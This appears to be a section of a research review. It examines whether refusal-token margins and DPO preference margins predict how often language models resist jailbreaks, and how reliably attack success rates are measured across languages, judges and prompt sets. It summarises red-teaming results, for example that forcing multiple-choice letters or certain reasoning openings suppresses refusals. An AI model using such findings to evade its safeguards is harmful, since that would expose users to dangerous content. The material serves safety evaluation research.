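For some model families, $\mathcal{R}$ contains only the token "I". *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests. After harmless requests, the most probable first token is "Here", at 0.26. However, a measure based on "I" would misclassify two possible openings that *COSMIC* (2025) points out, "I can do that!" and "Here's why I cannot help".

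Such cases are uncommon but not negligible. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's refusals of harmful prompts with its responses to successful jailbreak versions of the same prompts. In about 10% of these pairs, both responses began with the same word. The word that expresses the refusal can also come later. In ten refusals by Qwen2.5-7B that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examines, "sorry" is the third token and a word such as "cannot" is the seventh.

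Longer phrases reduce this ambiguity. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds the probabilities of a list of refusal openings, including "I cannot" and "It is not ethical". If no opening on such a list is the beginning of another, the sum is the probability that the response starts with one of them. If all responses that start this way are refusals, the sum is also a lower bound on the probability of refusing. This bound should be far tighter than the one from a single complete refusal, because it covers every continuation of each opening.

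The probability of a single phrase can still be far from the actual refusal rate. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" as a proxy for refusal in Llama-3.2-3B. They fitted a linear model to predict this log-probability from the language model's activations, then looked for the cut-off that best separated refused prompts from answered ones. On three sets of prompts, the cut-off was between −28.2 and −25.7, a probability below one in 100 billion. They explain that the phrase has a low log-probability even on prompts the model refuses. The values may help to rank prompts, but they don't estimate how often the model refuses.

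A tester comparing margins across models can use the same words for all of them or choose words for each. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses one list of eight refusal tokens and eight compliance tokens to keep its calculations comparable. Arditi and colleagues chose different tokens for each model family, and *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) selects them separately for each language, from the words that most often begin responses to harmful prompts. A shared list favours models that happen to refuse in those words. Tailored lists fit each model's usual wording better, but a tester has to generate responses to build them, and the resulting scores are based on different words.

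*Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes models trained to begin each response with a special token that marks it as a refusal or an answer. The text that follows may not match the token, so the researchers still used a language model as a judge to measure refusal rates.

Two studies use a closely related gap, the highest logit among refusal tokens minus the highest among compliance tokens. Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, found that this gap predicted refusals with a pooled AUC of 0.84 (0.66 to 0.98 in individual models). But when they pushed the gap below zero, only 48% of the responses were harmful. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, report that alignment widened the gap on 97.5 to 99.8% of toxic prompts, and they describe the gap's link to attack success rate as an internal consistency check.

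### Answer formats and reasoning models

Changing the answer format can also suppress refusal words without changing the question. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) put 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, asking each question in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. Llama refused some of the open-ended questions in most of ten attempts, but it almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, where the probability of its usual refusal token stayed near zero.

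The models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was also about the same whether or not they tended to refuse the open-ended versions. Epifantsev and colleagues traced the effect mainly to the instruction to answer with a letter. When they disabled the parts of Llama that most strongly promoted the answer letters, the probability of the refusal token rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. A token margin measured in one format is therefore a poor predictor of refusals in the other.

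Reasoning models are even harder to assess from the prompt alone. They write a chain of thought before the final answer, so their first token belongs to the reasoning and may be a word like "Okay". In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open reasoning models on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five final answers from each chain. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they came from the same chain of thought, so the reasoning influenced whether the model refused.

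In one case, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was given the same prompt with two different opening sentences for its reasoning, which had nearly the same meaning. Its compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.98 after one opening and 0.00 after the other, over 15 responses each. A margin measured before the reasoning began could not have predicted which outcome would occur, because the prompt was identical.

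Yamaguchi and colleagues chose that example from prompts with unusually variable outcomes. The models, especially Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, refused many other prompts every time, and a margin measured before generation might still work for those. For the variable prompts, a tester would have to sample several chains of thought and measure the margin after each one, at the start of the final answer. Park and colleagues tested only models that answer directly, so their AUCs may not carry over to reasoning models.

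## Does widening the margin by training make a model safer?

Training that widens preference margins can make a model much safer, but in some experiments the margin grew while the model refused no more often than before, or far less often. Training experiments are a stronger test than the comparisons above because researchers change the margin themselves and can see whether the model's behaviour changes. In the comparisons across languages, margin and ASR could both depend on something else, such as how well the model knows the language.

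Training that widens a model's margin also changes other things about the model. For example, training on refusals may raise both the margin and the refusal rate without one causing the other. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments that keep the training method and texts fixed and vary only the target margin.

### Training towards the English margin

Zhao and colleagues based a training method on the pattern they had found across languages. Multilingual reward gaP Optimization (MPO) takes the original model's length-normalised margin in its dominant language, which is English for Llama and Gemma, and trains the model towards that margin on the translated pair. It minimises

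$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta M_{\text{norm}}^{\text{target}} - M_{\text{norm}}^{\text{dominant}}\big)^2\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert h - h_{\text{ref}} \big\rVert^2\Big].$$

The first term compares the current margin in the target language with the original margin in the dominant language. If $\beta$ is 1, a Swahili pair with a margin of 0.05 and an English counterpart of 1.58 contributes $(0.05 - 1.58)^2 = 2.34$. Because the difference is squared, training raises a margin that is too small and lowers one that is too large. DPO's loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the margin grows. For Gemma and Qwen, $\beta$ was 1.5, so the first term reaches zero when the margin in the target language is two-thirds of the dominant language's.

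The second term protects the dominant language. Here $h$ is the model's internal activation at the last token of a text in that language, and $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's activation at the same place.

Every method in the comparison used the same 700 pairs, 100 in English and their translations into six languages. The table gives the average ASR on the MultiJail prompts, which were not in the training data. ORPO, which adds a term for the relative odds of the two responses to ordinary supervised training, was the strongest competing method on Llama and Gemma.

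| | Llama-3.1 | Gemma-2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.91% | 10.95% | 37.62% |
| SimPO | 23.02% | 11.32% | 36.51% |
| DPO | 14.65% | 10.64% | 36.03% |
| ORPO | 11.48% | 8.78% | 36.25% |
| MPO | 5.98% | 6.77% | 30.32% |

MPO helped Llama most in the languages where other methods did little. In Swahili, MPO lowered Llama's ASR from 37.78% to 10.79%, while DPO left it at 37.14%. In two further tests with pairs that the model had written or translated, MPO reached average ASRs of 4.69% and 5.61%, compared with 16.42% and 34.45% for DPO-based training.

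Zhao and colleagues also plotted Llama's margins after training. MPO produced larger margins than DPO in every language and a lower ASR in all six MultiJail languages. Among these versions of one model, wider margins were associated with safer behaviour.

SimPO's result is a reason not to credit the margin alone for lower ASR. SimPO also trains on the length-normalised margin, yet it reduced Llama's ASR much less and raised it in Swahili, to 42.22%. This may be because SimPO's target margin was lower. The settings Zhao and colleagues tried correspond to targets of 0.4 to 0.8, at most about half the English average of 1.58. Their plot leaves out SimPO, so it is unclear whether SimPO widened the margins less or whether widening them did less to reduce ASR.

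Qwen improved least, and its Swahili ASR was still 92.38% after MPO. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's difficulty following instructions in Bengali and Swahili. Training on a hundred preference pairs per language is unlikely to fix that difficulty.

MPO had little effect on general ability. Llama's average score on MT-Bench, which grades responses to open-ended instructions from 1 to 10, rose from 5.17 to 5.25, and its accuracy on multilingual MMLU fell from 48.5% to 47.9%. But none of the ability tests measures whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful, so part of the safety gain could come from the model refusing too often.

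### Changing only the target

The most informative experiment replaced the English margin with a constant. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama towards eight different values:

| Target margin | Average ASR on MultiJail | Average MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.91% | 5.17 |
| 0.1 | 56.91% | 4.82 |
| 0.5 | 21.17% | 5.09 |
| 1.0 | 7.20% | 4.99 |
| 1.58 | 5.13% | 5.17 |
| 2.0 | 2.12% | 4.47 |
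| 5.0 | 3.23% | 4.69 |
| 10.0 | 2.43% | 4.16 |
| 20.0 | 3.39% | 4.65 |
| English margin of each pair (MPO) | 5.98% | 5.25 |

As the target rises from 0.1 to 2.0, the ASR falls from 57% to 2%. Little besides the target differs between these runs, so this is good evidence that the margin and behaviour are causally linked. The lowest target made the model less safe. It is below Llama's original margins in Chinese, Korean and Arabic, so training presumably narrowed the margin in those languages. The ASR rose in all three, including from 17% to 63% in Arabic.

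Bengali and Swahili fit this pattern less well, because their ASRs also rose, to 59% and 85%, even though the target of 0.1 is slightly above their original margins. All the languages share the same weights, so narrowing the margin in some of them may have weakened refusals in the others.

Small targets also explain why training towards a margin sometimes made the model less safe, which could otherwise look like evidence against margins. When Zhao and colleagues used the Bengali margin as the target for the other languages, the average ASR rose to 58.20%. With the Swahili margin it rose to 44.50%, and with the Arabic margin it fell to 16.99%. Llama's average margins in these languages are 0.04, 0.05 and 0.60, so the results are roughly what we would expect from the constants 0.1 and 0.5.

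Zhao and colleagues conclude instead that English provides a better training signal and that a separate target for each pair works better than a single average. Their table gives little support for the second claim. A constant target of 1.58, the average English margin, produced a slightly lower ASR than MPO, although they describe the gain from the constant as limited. MPO's advantage was a slightly higher MT-Bench score.

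The size of the target can't be the whole explanation, though. Qwen's average margins in Chinese and English are almost the same, yet its ASR was 30.32% when MPO used the Chinese margins as targets and 35.61% when it used the English ones.

Raising the target margin above 2.0 brought no further gain in safety and reduced general ability. Llama's MT-Bench score in Arabic was 5.43 before training, 3.43 with a target of 2.0 and 3.06 with a target of 10. The model may also be unable to reach the largest targets, because a refusal's average log-probability cannot exceed 0. A margin of 20 therefore requires the tokens of the harmful answer to average −20 or less, a probability of about one in 500 million per token. Zhao and colleagues published the targets for these runs but not the margins the model reached.

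Removing length normalisation raised the average ASR to 45.13%, well above its level before training. Zhao and colleagues again attribute this to length bias. The loss may even have narrowed some margins. If a Swahili translation splits into more tokens than the English original, its raw margin may already be larger than the English one, in which case MPO would reduce it.

A KL penalty, which discourages changes to the model's output probabilities, gave an average ASR of 42.06%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the penalty restricting how far the margins can adjust. But a restriction alone should keep the ASR near its original 31.91%, so the increase still lacks a good explanation.

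### A near-perfect training score without refusals

The plainest counterexample is a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to make versions of the model refuse harmful requests. One used pairs from an existing dataset and another used about 28,400 pairs from other developers, and neither made the model safer.

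The remaining attempt is the most relevant because it paired good refusals with harmful answers the model had given. A round of 24 training steps had almost no effect on the margin. A round of 153 steps raised the average reference-adjusted margin to 1.03, and the margin was positive on nearly all training pairs. The model still refused none of 16 harmful prompts held out from training.

Menezes and colleagues blame teacher forcing. They argue that DPO can fit the preference pairs without changing the first token the model writes if the model has a strong tendency to comply and the dataset is small.

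The published figures make this plausible. Dividing DPO's scores by $\beta = 0.1$ gives the changes in log-likelihood. On average, the log-likelihood of the refusals rose by 8.5, which makes them about 4,900 times as likely, and that of the harmful answers fell by 1.8. A refusal that began with a likelihood of one in a trillion would now have a likelihood of about one in 200 million, so the model would still almost never write it. Together, the two changes raise the raw margin by 10.3, so any harmful answer that started out more than about 30,000 times as likely as its refusal would still be more likely.

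A DPO margin has no maximum, although Menezes and colleagues call the margin "perfect". Only the share of pairs with a positive margin can reach 100%. In DPO's formula, a margin of 1.03 corresponds to a 74% chance that a rater prefers the refusal, so the loss could still have fallen much further. More steps or a higher learning rate might have changed the model's behaviour.

The result is also uncertain because the test used only 16 prompts. If a model refuses none of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true refusal rate extends to about 19%. The result comes from the first generation of the model, and the researchers did not repeat it on the second. They also tested four training prompts, but it is unclear whether "complied 0/4" means that the model refused those requests or fulfilled them.

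When Menezes and colleagues trained the second generation directly on refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general data, its refusal rate on 218 held-out harmful prompts rose from roughly 1–3% to 97.2%, so a model of this size can learn to refuse. The two experiments used different data and different generations of the model, so comparing them doesn't establish that DPO was the problem. The DPO run shows that a model can rank nearly all its training pairs correctly and still show no sign of refusing, but not how common this is, especially in larger models.

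### When both likelihoods fall

In the Manacá run, the refusals became more likely. But preference training can also widen a margin while making both responses less likely, as long as the dispreferred one's likelihood falls more. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the preferred response's likelihood during such training "likelihood displacement". The lost probability goes to other responses, which is harmless if they are as good as the preferred one but can be disastrous if they have the opposite meaning.

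Suppose a model can give only two refusals and a range of harmful answers, and training prefers one refusal to the other:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred refusal | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Dispreferred refusal | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| All harmful answers | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Raw margin | +0.13 | +2.30 |
| Chance of refusing | 75% | 22% |

The margin rises from 0.13 to 2.30 because the probability of the dispreferred refusal falls almost to zero. The preferred refusal also loses half its probability, and the harmful answers gain all the probability that the two refusals lose.

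Razin and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They had each model write two responses to each of 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, and used 85% of the prompts for training. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals were preferred. If both responses had the same label, a reward model picked the preferred one.

DPO on these pairs cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The log-likelihood of the preferred responses dropped by an average of 48.1 in Llama and 59.2 in Gemma. Choosing at random between responses of the same type gave similar results, so the reward model's choices did not cause the problem.

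The preference pairs were the cause. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal to another.

A simplified theory explains why such similar responses are dangerous. Consider responses of a single token. The model computes each token's logit by comparing its internal state with a vector $W$ that belongs to that token. During training, the log-probability of any other token $z$ changes at a rate that depends on

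$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle,$$

plus a term that is the same for every such token. The tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point in the direction of the difference $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. When the two responses are similar, what they have in common cancels out, and the remaining difference may have little to do with the preferred response. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part of the difference that pointed along "No" had a length of 0.16, while the part at right angles to it had a length of 3.14.

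Experiments on single prompts confirmed that training can move probability to the opposite answer. Razin and colleagues trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40. By step 100, however, other spellings of "no" had gained the most, so the harmful shift was temporary in this case.

Razin and colleagues also tested a remedy in the safety experiment. They scored how similar the two responses in each pair were in the model's internal representation and trained on only the least similar 5%, fewer than 20 pairs. This raised refusal rates, but the preferred responses still became less likely, by 27.7 in Llama and 45.7 in Gemma. Another remedy, adding an ordinary supervised training term to the loss, made the preferred responses more likely but raised refusal rates less. The likelihood of the preferred response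 is therefore no more reliable than the margin as a guide to safety.

These results are weaker evidence against safety margins than they may seem, because a safety margin compares a refusal with a harmful answer, and most of the pairs that caused the harm contained two refusals. When Razin and colleagues used pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal, both labelled by people, the preferred responses became more likely and the refusal rates did not collapse. But a developer who monitored only the DPO margin during the harmful run would have seen it improve.

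### Ranking accuracy and win rate

In another 2024 study, Chen and colleagues examined the same problem for general preferences. They compared ranking accuracy with win rate, which is how often a judge prefers a model's responses to another model's.

Their analysis explains how DPO can lower its loss on a pair of responses and still leave the model ranking them incorrectly. Let $c$ be the reference model's log-likelihood for the dispreferred response minus its log-likelihood for the preferred one. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only if its DPO loss on that pair is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$.

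In the earlier example, training moved a raw margin from −30 to −10, so $c$ is 30. With $\beta = 0.1$, the adjusted margin is 2, and the loss has fallen by more than four-fifths, from 0.69 to 0.13. The harmful answer is still more likely, and the loss would have to fall below 0.049 to reverse the ranking.

Such reversals were rare when Chen and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model had originally ranked wrongly. Most of the gain in margin came from pairs the model already ranked correctly.

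Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge 500 of the model's responses at different stages of training. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. When they changed the loss to give the reference model more influence, the two measures stayed more closely linked. They suspect that pushing the margin too far damages the writing ability a model acquires in pretraining.

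Pythia is old and weak by current standards, and win rate measures general quality, not harm. But the later results for MPO show a similar pattern in Llama-3.1, where larger targets improved safety up to a point and then mainly reduced general ability.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that an evaluation based on preference data should respect both which responses people prefer and how often the model produces them, and proves that only forms of win rate do both. Ranking accuracy on fixed pairs fails the second requirement because the model may almost never write the responses in those pairs. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

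### The margin as a training target

Margin and behaviour moved together most clearly in MPO, which contrasts refusals with harmful answers and keeps the model close to its original state in English. They did not move together when the pairs mostly contained two refusals, or when training took the model far from its starting point. The Manacá pairs also contrasted refusals with harmful answers, so that contrast alone is not enough to ensure that a wider margin brings safer behaviour.

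A model trained on a margin can also meet the target in ways its developers did not intend. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of MPO that took the English margin from the model being trained instead of the frozen original. Training could then reduce the loss either by raising the margins in other languages or by lowering the one in English. Llama's ASR rose to an average of 64.7%, and in English it went from 14.60% to 56.51%. Its MT-Bench score hardly changed, at 5.15, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the problem. They point out that both margins could shrink towards zero under this loss, which would make the languages equal but all unsafe.

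This version of MPO did less harm to Gemma and Qwen, whose ASRs were 7.99% and 35.08%. Both were lower than before training but higher than with the frozen target. A badly chosen target therefore doesn't always lead to failure, so developers who test only one model may miss the risk.

A margin is also weaker evidence once a model has been trained to widen it. On the training pairs, a large margin mainly shows that the optimisation worked. New pairs are a better check, but if their refusals resemble those used in training, the model may score them highly regardless of what it would generate itself.

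The same margin may also correspond to a different level of safety after training. Before further training, Llama had an average English margin of 1.58 and an English ASR of 14.60% on MultiJail. When Zhao and colleagues trained it towards a constant margin of 1.58, equal to its original English average, the English ASR fell to 2.86%. With the same target, the ASR was 0.32% in Arabic and 13.97% in Swahili. The margins the model reached may have differed from the target, but an auditor could not assume that a margin of 1.58 means the same ASR before and after training, or in two languages of the trained model.

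## How reliable is the attack success rate as the yardstick?

Errors in measuring the attack success rate (ASR) can make a margin look like a better or worse predictor than it is. Random errors weaken the correlation between margin and ASR. Errors that are larger in languages the model handles less well can strengthen it, because margins also tend to be smaller in those languages. Both kinds of error could have affected the cross-language correlations in Zhao and colleagues' results.

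### How errors change a correlation

Suppose the errors in the margin and the ASR are random, and unrelated to each other and to the true values. The standard formula for their effect is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_M \, R_{\text{ASR}}}.$$

Each $R$ is a reliability, the share of a measurement's variance that comes from real differences between the languages, models or prompts compared. If the reliability is 0.9 for the margin and 0.7 for the ASR, a true correlation of −0.90 appears as about −0.71. A researcher might then blame the margin for failing to predict variation that is only noise in the ASR. The formula is exact for Pearson correlations, and rank correlations weaken in a similar way.

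Errors related to the margin behave differently. Let $H$ be the share of responses that are harmful and $U$ the share that have nothing to do with the request. If both count as successful attacks, then

$$\text{Cov}(M, \text{ASR}) = \text{Cov}(M, H) + \text{Cov}(M, U).$$

Poor command of a language can both shrink the margin and increase $U$, which makes the last term negative. As margins shrink, the ASR then rises more steeply than the rate of harmful answers.

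### Unrelated replies counted as successes

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o translate each response into English before labelling it as safe, unsafe or irrelevant, and they counted both unsafe and irrelevant responses as successful attacks. They describe this procedure for their benchmark tests but do not separately explain how they labelled the 100 prompts on which they also measured margins.

A made-up example shows how much this rule can matter. A model understands three languages to different degrees, but it refuses 80% of the requests it understands in each of them:

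| | Language A | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Refusals | 80% | 64% | 32% |
| Harmful answers | 20% | 16% | 8% |
| Unrelated replies | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| ASR, counting unrelated replies | 20% | 36% | 68% |
| ASR, counting only harmful answers | 20% | 16% | 8% |

The rank correlation between margin and attack success rate is −1 if unrelated replies count as successes and +1 if they don't. Among the relevant replies, the share of harmful answers is 20% in every language, so it doesn't vary with the margin.

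Something like this probably happened in Qwen2.5, because its many off-topic replies in Bengali and Swahili counted as successes. Zhao and colleagues describe Qwen as weaker in these languages than Llama and Gemma, so the inflation may be smaller in those two models. Publishing the three labels separately would show how much of each correlation comes from unrelated replies.

Translation can also introduce errors by turning broken Swahili into fluent English or losing the detail that made an answer harmful. Zhao and colleagues defend the step by citing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4o, which emphasises support for Swahili and Bengali.

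Ifebi and colleagues used the safety classifier WildGuard as their judge, and they also counted unrelated replies as successes if those replies passed the coherence filter. Nearly all responses passed, which they take as confirmation that differences in ASR reflect real safety failures. The filter can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't check whether a reply is relevant to the prompt.

Other evaluations treat such replies the opposite way. According to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), the StrongReject judge is instructed to count irrelevant and non-specific responses as refusals and give them a harm score of 0.

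### Loose and strict success in Bengali

Even without unrelated replies, changing the definition of success can reverse which language looks safer. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on BanglaSafe, a set of 879 prompts about crimes and abuses in Bangladesh. A native speaker wrote 309 of the prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 generated the rest, and native speakers reviewed them. The prompts fall into five conditions that differ in language and style.

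Claude Opus 4.7 also labeled each response as a refusal, a discussion of only law and policy, partial help such as naming methods, or fully harmful operational detail. The loose attack success rate (ASR) counts partial and fully harmful responses as successes, and the strict ASR counts only fully harmful ones.

| | Loose ASR | Strict ASR |
|---|---|---|
| English, direct | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| English, institutional | 53.4% | 20.8% |
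| Bengali, formal | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Bengali, colloquial | 45.8% | 7.7% |
| Bengali, institutional | 55.7% | 14.0% |

Formal Bengali is less safe than direct English under the loose rule but safer under the strict one, because it drew more partial answers (about 50% of responses, compared with 32%) and fewer harmful ones. Across the five conditions, the rank correlation between loose and strict ASR, calculated from the table, is only +0.10. A margin that ordered the conditions perfectly by loose ASR would have a rank correlation of −1 with loose ASR but −0.10 with strict ASR.

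Both definitions of attack success rate (ASR) are reasonable. The looser one measures how often a model gives any real help, and the strict one measures how often it gives detailed help. Preference pairs involve a similar choice, because the dispreferred response can be vague or detailed. A margin built on detailed answers might track the strict ASR better, but Islam and colleagues did not measure margins.

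The strict figures are less certain than their narrow confidence intervals make them look. Two native speakers independently labelled 300 responses, and their agreement on the four labels was a Cohen's kappa of 0.286, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.586 when Islam and colleagues merged the labels into safe and unsafe under the loose rule. They conclude that the boundary between partial and harmful answers, on which the strict ASR depends, is subjective.

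A single ASR for a language also depends on the style of the prompts, and a machine translator typically produces only one style. When Islam and colleagues compared matched Bengali prompts, the loose ASR was 17 points higher for formal prompts than for colloquial ones.

Two studies found very different ASRs for Llama-3.1-8B on Bengali prompts. On BanglaSafe, its loose ASR was 8.4% across five conditions. Since 62% of the prompts are in some form of Bengali, its ASR on those prompts can't exceed 14%, even if every success came from them. Zhao and colleagues measured 55% in Bengali. The cause of the gap is unclear because the studies differ in their prompts, translation and definitions of success, and BanglaSafe has no separate label for unrelated replies.

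### Weak answers that pass for robustness

A model that writes a language badly can look safer than it is if an answer must be fully harmful to count. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 1,800 jailbreak prompts in each of four Indian languages. Gemini-2.5-Flash rated each response from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. The average attack success rate was 72.3% in Hindi but 58.6% in Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues warn that the lower rate may reflect shorter or less coherent answers rather than better safety.

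The breakdown for Llama-3.1-8B supports the warning:

| Rating | Hindi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|
| 1: explicit refusal | 15.3% | 3.4% |
| 2: hints or theory | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| 3: partial help | 8.2% | 24.6% |
| 4 or 5: successful attack | 71.6% | 65.1% |

Llama has a lower attack success rate in Punjabi than in Hindi, although it refuses far less often in Punjabi. Counting partial help as a success would raise the rates to 79.8% in Hindi and 89.7% in Punjabi, reversing their order.

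Mondal and colleagues also instructed a model to answer in English when given Punjabi prompts about illegal activity. The ASR rose from 68.9% to 82.2%, which suggests that the model's poor Punjabi had made some answers less harmful. But the instruction may also have weakened refusals, and they report no comparable test in Hindi or another language that the model writes well. English also does not always lead to more harmful answers, since fully English prompts had an average ASR of 66.2%, lower than the average for Hindi.

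Some low rates do come with refusals. Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat, a model trained mainly on Hindi and English, had an ASR of 23.2% in Punjabi, where it explicitly refused 55.0% of the prompts, compared with only 15.0% in Hindi.

A strict definition of success could hide a real link between small margins and weak safety, while counting unrelated replies as successes can exaggerate one. A researcher testing margins should calculate the correlation under both definitions and also report refusal rates.

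### Errors by the judge

Even with a fixed definition of harm, the wording of a judge's instructions can change the result. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had six models each answer 400 HarmBench prompts once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same responses under 12 sets of instructions. For DeepSeek V3, the share judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Changing only the surface wording of the instructions moved the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points.

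DeepSeek V3's rate changed the most, while GPT-4.1's changed by only 2.1 points. Much of the variation came from copyright prompts, which made up a quarter of the set. The harmful rate changed by 39.6 points on those prompts and by at most 5.4 points in each of the other six categories. Judges' wording is therefore probably a smaller problem for tests on weapons or cybercrime than the headline figure suggests.

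DeepSeek V3 was consistently the least safe model and MiniMax M2 generally the safest, but the order of the models in between changed with the judge's instructions. When Zhang resampled the prompts, the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the instructions in 83.6% of the samples. A margin could therefore rank two such models correctly according to one judge and wrongly according to another. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from the study which instructions were most accurate.

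A judge that is equally strict in every language has little effect on a rank correlation, because the order of the languages stays the same. Mondal and colleagues had people label 100 responses in each language and found that the ASR from their judge was higher than the ASR from human labels by 8 points in Bengali, 7 in Marathi, 5 in Hindi and 4 in Punjabi. The order of the four languages was the same with both sets of labels.

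Islam and colleagues had a second model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, relabel all 15,822 responses. Under its labels, the loose ASR fell from 53.6% to 50.0%, but the two judges ranked the 18 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. Specialised safety classifiers differed much more. gpt-oss-safeguard agreed fairly well with the main judge (kappa 0.667), while Llama Guard 4 agreed barely more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.014).

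A stricter threshold alone can't explain the disagreement with Llama Guard 4, although Islam and colleagues attribute it to one because the classifier flagged 15.4% of responses, close to the strict ASR. If every response it flagged had been among those the main judge labelled partial or harmful, kappa would have been about 0.27. Llama Guard 4 also ranked the five conditions very differently from the strict ASR. It flagged only 3.3% of responses in the institutional English condition, which had the highest strict ASR, and the rank correlation between its rates and the strict ASRs is −0.80. Park and colleagues' study of token margins used an older classifier from the same family to label attacks, but those attacks were in English, where the classifier may work better.

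Some judge errors could favour a particular predictor. *HarmMetric Eval* reports that judge models overrate empty promises such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with nothing after it. The JailbreakBench judge gave such responses an average of 0.961 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its instructions class them as harmless. A token margin also counts "Sure" as a sign of compliance. If a model often makes empty promises, the margin and the judge will be wrong about the same responses, so the margin will seem more accurate than it is.

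Judges can also fail to give any label. Menezes and colleagues found that their judge model declined to score two of the six safety items in a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, whatever the response. The judge's interface returned the refusal as a normal reply, not an error, so the items dropped out of the total without warning, and the team had to correct eight earlier reports.

The same fault would bias an ASR if a judge declined to label the most dangerous material. Suppose 22 of 100 attacks succeed and the judge skips ten responses, including eight of the successes. The ASR becomes 14 out of 90, or 15.6%, instead of 22%. Researchers should therefore publish the number of missing labels for each language and model.

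### Sampling error

An ASR of 22% on 100 prompts, which is what Llama scored in Chinese in the comparison with margins, has a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 31%. With 315 prompts, the size of MultiJail, the interval would be about 18% to 27%. Three successes in 60 attacks, as in two of Park and colleagues' conditions, give an ASR of 5% with an interval of 1.7% to 13.7%. (These are Wilson intervals, which work better for small samples and extreme rates than the usual plus-or-minus formula.)

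Sampling error hardly affects the correlations across languages, because ASRs differ so much from one language to another. A calculation from Zhao and colleagues' ASRs suggests that it accounts for about 9% of the variance between languages in Gemma, 4% in Llama and 1% in Qwen. If the errors are random, even Gemma's 9% would weaken a correlation by only about 5%. Sampling error matters more for close comparisons, such as Llama's 55% in Bengali and 57% in Swahili, which could easily reverse order with new prompts.

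Using the same prompts in every language makes the rates easier to compare, since an unusually difficult set raises them all together. Researchers can then use a paired test, which counts only the prompts where two outcomes differ. Menezes and colleagues used one to compare models, after expanding their safety test from 16 prompts to 218. They note that with 16 prompts, even rates of 93.8% and 75% have overlapping intervals.

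A confidence interval of this kind also treats the prompts as a random sample of harmful requests, which benchmarks are not. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much attack success varied between its 363 prompts. A prompt one standard deviation above the average had about 5.7 times the odds of success. The paper concluded that the choice of prompts accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model, so an ASR depends heavily on which prompts a benchmark includes.

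### Grading the harm

A yes-or-no label also discards the severity of a response. Suppose people rate 100 responses from each of two models on a scale from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses rated 1 | 80 | 60 |
| Responses rated 2 | 0 | 40 |
| Responses rated 5 | 20 | 0 |
| ASR, counting ratings above 1 | 20% | 40% |
| ASR, counting ratings of 4 and 5 | 20% | 0% |
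| Average rating | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Model B has twice Model A's ASR if every rating above 1 counts as a success, but its average response is less harmful.

Ford and colleagues used this scale to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. They gave each model the prompts in US English and Mexican Spanish, with and without an image. Nine native speakers of each language rated the responses, for a total of 52,272 ratings.

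They defined an attack as successful if the rating was above 1, so the ASR is calculated from the harm ratings and isn't an independent check on them. Both outcomes produced the same overall order:

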